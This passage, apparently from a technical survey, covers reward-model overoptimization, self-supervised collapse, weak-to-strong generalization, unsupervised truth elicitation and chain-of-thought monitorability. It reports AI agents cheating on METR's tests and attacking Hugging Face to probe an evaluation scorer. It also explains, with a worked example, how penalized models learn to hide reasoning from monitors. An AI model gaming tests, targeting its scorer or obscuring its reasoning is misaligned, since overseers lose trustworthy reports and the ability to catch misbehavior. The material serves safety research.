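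They applied the pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the language model had moved, they used the KL divergence from its starting version, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes its own answers than the old one did. Best-of-$n$ has a KL of about $\log n - 1$ for large $n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9. With $d$ for the square root of the KL, the gold score followed

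$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. The starting model scores 0, and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

The slope of the first formula is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With the round values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, chosen here for illustration, the curve looks like this:

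| $d$ | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The proxy score rises throughout training, so reinforcement learning does move the model toward the proxy's optimum, as Cotra and Christiano expect. The true quality of the answers eventually falls below its starting level.

The formulas predict well within their setting. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

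The proxy and gold curves separate for two reasons. First, the proxy contains random error, so picking answers with high proxy scores partly picks answers whose error happens to be in their favor. If the error varies as much as the true quality does, about half of any gain in the proxy score is real. This effect alone only slows progress, so it can't explain why the gold score falls. Second, optimization can produce answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to these. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

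Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed under reinforcement learning. In the example, cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to about 20 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. Using a larger language model, however, didn't lead to more exploitation of the proxy. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable model automatically finds more ways to exploit its reward, but it comes from only two sizes of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

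*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the rates at which GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that extra capacity can reduce some kinds of overoptimization.

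The newest test in this setup, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), varied the amount of feedback from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score reached at any optimization pressure grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, plus a constant, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57.1%. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

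They also derive the law from a simple model in which each possible answer has a random quality and the comparisons reveal some of it. If $K$ is the allowed KL, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful amount of pressure therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Raising $K$ by 1 without waste takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

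In this model the best proxy is the expected quality given the comparisons. Its score is right on average, so optimizing it harder never makes the answers worse on average, although the gain stops growing. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from how a real reward model errs on unfamiliar answers, and not from the shortage of data as such. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted samples from a fixed model and didn't train any language model with reinforcement learning, so we can't infer much from their results about what happens when training itself produces new kinds of answers.

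Developers can also replace the proxy during training, using fresh labels on the model's latest answers. Assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. With the illustrative values, four rounds would add 1.9 at $d = 2.72$. The real benefit seems to be smaller. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model slows overoptimization but that the gains shrink from round to round. Still, fresh labels change the objective, so the model has no single optimum to approach.

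### Scale in SimSiam

With reinforcement learning on a proxy, more pressure moved the model toward the proxy's optimum. SimSiam, where the update doesn't follow the slope of the loss, has no such simple pattern. Li and colleagues had found that a small encoder partly collapses on ImageNet while a ResNet-50 does not, so a larger model ended up further from the useless optimum. But the number of parameters isn't what mattered:

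| Encoder | Numbers passed between blocks | Parameters | Linear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, narrow | 512 | 11.7 million | 30.0% |
| 34 layers, narrow | 512 | 21.8 million | 16.8% |
| 50 layers, narrow | 512 | 31.9 million | 17.5% |
| 26 layers, wide | 2,048 | 16.0 million | 61.7% |
| 50 layers, wide | 2,048 | 25.6 million | 68.1% |

Adding layers to a narrow network made the collapse worse, even when it more than doubled the number of parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that a narrow network can lose information at each additional layer.

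More data also pushed the small models toward collapse. Li and colleagues trained every model for the same 500,000 steps but on different fractions of ImageNet. Like the 18-layer model, the 34-layer model did best on a small part of the dataset, in its case 10%. With more images, its accuracy on the nearest-neighbor test fell even though its loss on held-out images kept improving.

Longer training could have the same effect. On Places365, a set of 1.8 million scene photographs, the 18-layer model performed best about a fifth of the way through training and then collapsed over the rest.

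Li and colleagues then changed only the order of the data, keeping the loss, networks and number of steps the same. They split ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained on each in turn, discarding it afterward. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 44.5% for the 18-layer model and from 16.8% to 45.0% for the 34-layer model. The 50-layer model, which hadn't collapsed before, fell from 68.1% to 55.9%. Training on chunks first and then on the whole dataset worked best for the two smaller models, which reached 48.3% and 50.3%. They began to collapse again at the start of the second phase, but they had entered it far enough from collapse to recover.

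BYOL with an 18-layer encoder reached 47.6% with ordinary training and did not collapse. Its EMA target therefore matters for small models on large datasets, although it had seemed unnecessary in the experiments with a ResNet-50.

Deeper networks and more data moved SimSiam closer to its optimum, while wider encoders, smaller datasets and altered data order moved it away. Scaling up therefore doesn't consistently bring methods of this kind closer to the optimum. A general trend toward the optimum is more plausible for policy gradient, because its average step increases the reward, but Shang and colleagues' theorem shows that this increase can be very slow for a very long time.

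### Gaming in frontier systems

The language models in these experiments are small or old. For the most capable systems, outsiders can usually see only how a finished model behaves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.

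The cheating made it impossible to measure the model's ability well. METR estimates a *time horizon*, the length of software task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
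| nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | more than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks, it also thinks the model was not far beyond its competitors.

This is good evidence that specification gaming can be common in a very capable model. It fits the claim that more skilled models get closer to the optimum, because a model that is better at finding flaws in a test can score closer to the maximum. But one model isn't enough to show a trend, and METR adds that the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. Its comparison also doesn't separate the effects of capability, the amount of reinforcement learning and the quality of the tests OpenAI used in training.

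METR's tests leave open whether the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, one that pursues the reward signal for its own sake. The tests didn't update the model's weights, so the model received no reward in the training sense. It could have cheated because training had strengthened a habit of passing tests by any available route, or because it reasoned about what a scorer would accept. METR's testing focused on capabilities and wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart.

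In a more serious case in July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder wrote that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR, which had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

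This goes beyond hard-coding a few test results, because the agents targeted whatever assigned the score. Turner named deceiving whatever assigns the reward as one of the behaviors that would be evidence against his view. The case still falls short of his conditions. It happened in an evaluation, not in a controlled training experiment. Many of the agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks, so they never had to choose between finishing the task and getting a high score. Some agents also risked failing their own task to get information that would help the others, which an agent that cared only about its own reward would have no obvious reason to do.

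The agents might have been pursuing high scores for their own sake, or they might have learned to keep looking for any way to pass and treated the scorer as one more obstacle. METR read about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning, relying heavily on AI systems that it describes as often unreliable. Its investigation did not cover the training that came before the incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to find out what motives drove such incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to them. A forecaster would need the second answer, which neither the June tests nor the August report can provide.

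Counting incidents in later models may not settle the question either, because a lower rate could mean that developers had trained the tendency away or that models had become better at avoiding detection. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was so easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it.

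## Training on weak labels or none, and the role of stopping early

Debate is one response to questions that people can't check themselves. Researchers have also tried training models on labels that are often wrong, or on no labels at all. Unlike debate, these methods resemble BYOL, because they often produce useful models even though a model that copies mistakes or is confidently wrong can score best on their objectives.

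### A strong student with a weak teacher

*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers and ends up more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the term at OpenAI. They used a weak model teaching a strong one as a substitute for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their experiment had three steps:

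1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model, the teacher, on correct labels, and record its predictions on new examples. These predictions are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the *ceiling*, which estimates what the student could do with perfect supervision.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

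$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

A student that fitted its training labels perfectly on unlimited data would reproduce the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, and so would do no better than the teacher. In practice, students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, though by very different amounts. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

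| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| chess puzzles | close to zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps between teacher and student |
| predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The third task, predicting preferences, is the closest to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. On chess, larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones. Training in steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped on chess but made little difference on the language tasks and none on the preference task.

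Burns and colleagues also saw students move toward the optimum during training. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the dataset. The student was learning the teacher's systematic errors, not memorizing repeated examples, since it had not yet seen any example twice.

On the language tasks, stopping at the moment of highest true accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which developers wouldn't have for work they can't grade, and Burns and colleagues call this kind of stopping "cheating". When they chose the stopping point using weak labels, they lost about 10 of the 15 points.

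### Rewarding the student's own confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. A simplified version treats the student's leading answer as a second label. Suppose the weak label for a statement is "false", and the student currently gives "true" a probability of 80%. If its own answer has weight 0.75 and the weak label has weight 0.25, training settles at a 75% probability of "true", so the student keeps its answer. With the weights reversed, the probability of "true" falls below 50%, the student's leading answer becomes "false" too, and training then takes the probability of "true" to zero.

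With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the benefit of ideal stopping from 15 points to about 5, so it provided much of the protection that stopping early had. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller students.

The confidence term favors the student's existing predictions, right or wrong. If the weak label had been right in the example above, the same weights would have preserved the student's mistake. The method therefore depends on the student having learned more than the teacher before this training starts.

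Developers without correct labels can measure how often the student agrees with the teacher, but agreement is weak evidence of the student's accuracy. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student gives the same answer on 85% of them. The student could be right on anywhere from 55% of the questions, if it is wrong in every disagreement, to 85%, if it is right in every disagreement. Only complete agreement is easy to interpret, because it means the student has become a copy of the teacher.

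### Why stopping early can help

Pretrained students' success might come entirely from their pretraining. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, proved that the effect can also occur without any pretraining. They used *random feature networks*, which have two layers of weights. The first layer is random and fixed, and only the second is trained. The teacher is trained on the correct answers and fits them as well as its small size allows. The student has many more units, and its second-layer weights start at zero and are trained on the teacher's outputs by gradient flow.

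The proof works because the student learns different patterns at different speeds. If the teacher's function is a sum of independent patterns with coefficients $c_i$, the student's coefficient on pattern $i$ after training for a time $t$ is

$$(1 - e^{-\psi_i t})\,c_i,$$

where $\psi_i$ is a speed that depends on the network and the data. If the truth consists of fast patterns and the teacher's errors mostly of slow ones, the student learns the truth first.

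Suppose the true function is a single pattern with a coefficient of 1, which the student learns at speed 1. The teacher gives this pattern a coefficient of 0.9 and adds a spurious pattern with a coefficient of 0.3, which the student learns at speed 0.01. The teacher's squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$.

| Time | Student's true pattern | Student's spurious pattern | Loss on the teacher's labels | Error against the truth |
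|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.899 | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.190 | 0.012 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.100 |

At time 7, the student's error is about a ninth of the teacher's. With more training, the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. The loss falls the whole time, so developers can't tell from it that the student was better earlier. More examples labeled by the same teacher wouldn't help, because the loss on those falls too.

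The student's advantage has a limit. Even a student that ignored the spurious pattern completely would learn a coefficient of only 0.9 for the true one, which leaves an error of 0.01, the square of the teacher's error. Medvedev and colleagues prove more generally that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's. Their result doesn't cover students that start from pretrained weights, because pretraining can give them information that the teacher lacks.

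If the speeds in the example are swapped, so that the student learns the spurious pattern quickly and the true one slowly, its error never falls below 0.10. Early stopping therefore protects against the teacher's errors only if the student learns them more slowly than the truth. Burns and colleagues worried that this condition might fail with human teachers. Future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, so people's errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's.

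### Newer results on weak teachers

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time. In these formulas, the student's error can't be less than the square of the teacher's, and for simple targets, stopping at the right time reaches this minimum up to a constant factor. For example, if the data have 100 dimensions, the teacher has 10,000 units and the true function is linear, the teacher's error is on the order of 1/100 and the student's is on the order of 1/10,000. Without early stopping, the student reproduces the teacher.

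The best stopping time depends on the true function, because more complex functions take longer to learn. If the true function mixes simple and complex parts, one stopping time may not suit both, and the student may improve less. The student also can't recover parts of the function that the teacher was too small to learn. The formulas match simulations closely, but applying them to actual networks depends on an unproved assumption about randomness.

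A student can also be protected from errors in weak labels without stopping early. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), teacher and student both train with an explicit penalty on large weights, and a student that learns only from the teacher's labels can have an error that shrinks faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* studies classification in very high dimensions with weak labels that are barely better than guessing. *Benign overfitting* means that a model fits noisy labels and still predicts well, so in such cases copying the training labels doesn't have to ruin the student. According to Oliveira and Paquette, this line of work finds a transition between random guessing and perfect generalization.

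The evidence from trained language models is mostly consistent with the case for stopping early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which combines bounds on the student's error with language-model experiments, concludes that a strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels. But none of these results gives developers a way to find the right time to stop without some knowledge of the ground truth.

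### Looking for truth without labels

*Contrast-consistent search*, which Collin Burns and three co-authors proposed in 2022, uses no labels in training. It is meant to find what a language model represents as true, even if the model's output differs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the method.

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
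2. Run both texts through the language model and record its activations, the numbers that one of its inner layers computes.
3. Rescale the activations of the "Yes" texts to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and do the same separately for the "No" texts.
4. Train a *probe*, a small linear classifier, to turn the activations into a probability that each text is true.

If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

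$$\underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency part requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything meets this requirement perfectly but is useless, like BYOL's constant encoder, so the confidence part penalizes that solution.

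| Probe's answers $(p^+, p^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0), meaning "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), meaning "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the probe gives both texts the same probability, its lowest possible loss is 0.20, reached when that probability is 0.4. A confident answer brings the loss to zero, so the confidence term rules out a probe that always assigns equal probabilities, as the variance term in VICReg rules out a constant encoder.

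But the loss is zero whether the confident answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any way of sorting questions into two groups can reach the best possible loss. For 100 questions, that gives $2^{100}$ optimal sets of yes-or-no answers, including one that gets every answer backwards. The original method decides which direction is true by checking accuracy, which requires at least a few labels.

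Answering "yes" to every question would also give a loss of zero, but the rescaling in step 3 makes this impossible for a linear probe. After rescaling, the probe's average score before conversion to a probability is the same for the "Yes" texts as for the "No" texts, so the scores can't be high for all of one group and low for all of the other.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows which solutions exist, not which ones training finds, so they also ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a movie review and applied the method to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Many probes detected which word was present with 100% accuracy but did no better than chance on the review's sentiment. In another, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her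 opinion instead of the sentiment.

The loss can't distinguish truth from any other clear division of the questions, so the language model's activations and the probe's random starting weights determine the result. Developers could train many probes from different starts and look for disagreement. This would have exposed the Banana and Shed problem, where results differed between starts, but it would not have helped in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, where the probes no longer differed in this way.

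Other methods that use no labels, including principal component analysis, learned the same distractions. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in more sophisticated methods, particularly when a model represents what another person or character believes. They recommend using their experiments as sanity checks for new methods.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to give such methods a stronger signal. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a dataset with a pretrained model and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for labels that the model can predict from each other. This *mutual predictability* is

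$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other examples with their labels}\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$. A set of labels scores well if it seems to follow a single concept that the model recognizes. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats this score as a cheaper stand-in for the joint probability of all the labels together, and relates it to an approximation that physicists and statisticians use.

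Giving every example the same label can also score well, because a model that sees only "True" will predict "True" next. Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the other is about whether writing correct code or hacking the tests is more harmless. Suppose the model assigns 90% probability to each correct label given the other three, but 97% to "True" given three claims labeled "True". The correct labels then score $4\ln 0.9 = -0.42$, while four "True" labels score higher, at $4\ln 0.97 = -0.12$.

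The method therefore adds simple rules of logical consistency. Two different answers to a math problem can't both be correct, and response A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is $\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)$ minus the number of contradictions, where $\alpha$ starts at 50. In the example, the four "True" labels have a penalty of 4, because the formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders. They still win, with a score of −10.1 against −21.1 for the correct labels. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left substantial inconsistencies, so the search also repairs contradictions directly:

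1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the labels so far.
3. Whenever two labels contradict each other, try every consistent pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. Otherwise accept it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

The rules mattered much more for some tasks than others. Without them, the search almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The rule for TruthfulQA and the math problems only forbids marking two different answers "True", so labeling everything "False" would satisfy it. Something else must keep the search from doing that, presumably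 the model's own judgments.

These are the test accuracies after fine-tuning, except in the last column, which shows the best probe from contrast-consistent search:

| Task | Internal Coherence Maximization | Trusted or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
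| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – |

The Alpaca comparison uses ordinary human labels, one per example, and the others use the benchmark's correct labels. People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog task, so the method brought out an ability that would not have been visible from human labels.

Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model. The method labeled 5,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's production human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on math and code. These scores came from a reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they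 measure agreement with that model and don't directly measure whether people were better off.

The method fails when the wanted concept isn't prominent in the starting model. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poems in which the preferred poem always mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. Accuracy was no better than chance. The search can still produce labels that fit together well, because the labels can follow some other standard for a good poem.

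Developers without trusted labels could notice the constant-label failure by counting the labels. They could not detect the poem failure this way, because the score measures the labels' coherence, and labels for the wrong concept can be perfectly coherent. So Wen and colleagues say people still need to check whether the model has interpreted its instructions as intended. In a test on TruthfulQA, starting from entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, because the search could correct them. But starting with random labels for the whole dataset often left the search stuck in a poor solution.

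### Training for confidence

*Entropy minimization* uses even less. It trains a model to be more certain of what it already tends to say. The *entropy* of a model's next-token distribution is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero when one token has all the probability, so the loss is lowest for a model that always gives the same answer with complete confidence. Whether the answer is right makes no difference.

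A question with two possible answers shows what this does. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of the right answer and $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ its probability. Gradient flow on the entropy gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta\,p(1-p),$$

so $\theta$ moves away from zero in whichever direction it started. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time ends up always right, and one that gives it 40% of the time ends up always wrong. Both start with the same entropy and reach the same optimum.

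Suppose a model has 100 questions and starts at 60% accuracy on 70 of them and 40% on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 54% before training and 70% at the optimum. If it instead started at 60% on only 30 questions and 40% on the other 70, its average accuracy would fall from 46% to 30%. The model learns nothing new in either case, since picking the untrained model's most likely answer to each question would have the same effect.

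Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested three ways to reduce the entropy of a model's outputs: fine-tuning to minimize it directly, reinforcement learning with low entropy as the reward, and adjusting the token scores during generation without changing any weights. On Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning version performed about as well as or better than methods that used 60,000 labeled examples. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at math, and there was no gain on a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality.

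The protections in these runs were separate from the entropy term. Agarwal and colleagues stopped their reinforcement learning runs early based on a validation set. They also added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but its weight was only 0.001, and they say it didn't affect the entropy minimization.

A related method measures entropy over meanings instead of tokens. It samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and trains the model to concentrate its answers in fewer groups. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) justifies the method by citing earlier evidence that models are less accurate when their answers vary more in meaning. In its experiments, training without labels raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

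Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one math problem for 10 steps. The model improved from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH-500 and from 29.2% to 51.1% on average over six benchmarks. The same model had also improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, so part of the gain may again reflect habits it already had, or a low baseline.

Their longer runs show that the stopping time matters. The average score on four math benchmarks peaked at around step 10 and then declined, while the entropy kept falling. They attribute the decline to overconfidence. In the two-answer example, more training never hurts a question where the correct answer started out more likely, so the decline must come from something the example leaves out. One possibility is that training the model to be more confident on one problem also changes its answers to others, because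 they all depend on the same weights.

The average math score could also differ by a factor of two across 16 runs with identical settings but different random seeds. Applying 10 steps of the method to a model already trained with reinforcement learning lowered its average score from 44.1% to 39.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the score only from 23.6% to 24.3%.

The method also uses some labels. Gao, Chen and colleagues chose the training problem by sampling the model's answers and looking for problems it got right only some of the time, which requires knowing the right answers. They also used benchmark scores to identify step 10 as the peak. Developers without trusted answers would see only the entropy, which falls both while the model improves and while it gets worse.

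They also couldn't rely on the model's confidence as a warning sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also greatly reduce a model's entropy, and that larger drops go with worse *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Entropy minimization relies on confident answers tending to be correct, and training that raises confidence can make that less true.

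## Readable reasoning and short-sighted goals: properties the loss does not protect

If a model's confidence is a poor warning sign, developers can look at its reasoning instead. Current language models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, which people can mostly read, although no term in the training objective rewards readability. Some other safety properties also come from the training procedure rather than the objective, such as the tendency of some systems to ignore how their present outputs affect their future inputs. Like the varied outputs of SimSiam's encoder, these properties can disappear when the procedure changes, even if the objective stays the same.

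### Why models reason in readable text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models put their reasoning into words.

Hard problems force models to reason in writing. Nearly all leading language models are *Transformers*, which compute each token by passing numbers upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top layers can get back to the bottom ones only as a written token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The model needs at least ten passes through its layers, so it has to write at least nine tokens. Models also often reason in writing on easier problems, out of habit.

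Neither reason explains why people can read the result, because a model could use the same tokens as a private code. Korbak and colleagues attribute readability to pretraining on human text, which gives models a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary meanings.

Reinforcement learning on answers puts little pressure on this tendency. If a model writes the reasoning $c$ and then the answer $y$ to a question $x$, the policy gradient step is

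$$\eta\, r(y)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big].$$

The reward depends only on the answer, but it multiplies the gradients for both the reasoning and the answer, so the update strengthens whatever reasoning came before a good answer. Plain English and a private shorthand therefore earn the same average reward if they lead to right answers equally often. If the shorthand is right 2 percentage points more often, then with a learning rate of 1, a model that starts out using it 1% of the time would use it half the time after about 5,400 average steps. A model that starts at 0.1% would need about 51,000. Pretraining keeps reasoning readable by making the alternatives rare, but enough reinforcement learning can undo this if an alternative has any advantage.

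A *monitor*, usually another language model, can read the reasoning and flag signs of misbehavior. It has caught models writing things like "Let's hack" before they exploited a flaw in a test. Korbak and colleagues nevertheless call this *monitorability* fragile, and list four changes that could reduce it:

- much more reinforcement learning on outcomes, which does not reward readability;
- rewards for the reasoning itself, for example for being short or inoffensive;
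- indirect pressure, for example when the answers have to look good and the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning;
- architectures that can do long computations without writing anything down.

### Penalties that reach the reasoning

According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model penalized when a monitor flags its reasoning may learn reasoning that still contains the bad behavior but no longer reveals it to the monitor. OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that cannot see the reasoning, but the paper finds that this can also hide bad behavior, in two ways.

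Grading only the final answer can still make a model's reasoning less revealing, for two reasons. The first is that a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may come to make all its text look safe. The second follows from the formula above. Suppose each question comes with a hint that gives away the answer, and a penalty of 1 applies whenever the final answer mentions the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint, the answer does so 50% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time. Reasoning that leaves out the hint then gets 0.4 more reward on average, although the grader never reads it. A model whose reasoning leaves out the hint 10% of the time would leave it out 50% of the time after about 33 average steps, while relying on the hint as much as before.

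The experiments included a task much like this one. The penalized model kept taking its answers from the hint but mentioned it far less often in its reasoning. Two changes to the training helped: using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, and removing the penalty from the part of the update that strengthens the reasoning. On this task, though, using both left the model earning almost no reward. The model could also succeed without the reasoning it left out, so the effect threatens reasoning that a model writes out of habit more than reasoning it needs to write.

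OpenAI aims to keep automated graders from reading a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has not always managed to. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders had access to the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's own analysis found little sign of damage, and the reviewer mostly agreed. Developers therefore have to check what graders can read, since software can expose the reasoning to them without anyone deciding to.

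### The decline in 2026

Early in 2026, models seemed barely able to disguise their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that gave more than 13 leading models instructions about how to reason, such as not using the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. Most models complied less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model from March, complied 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced this ability more than tenfold. OpenAI said models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor at the time, but warned that this could change.

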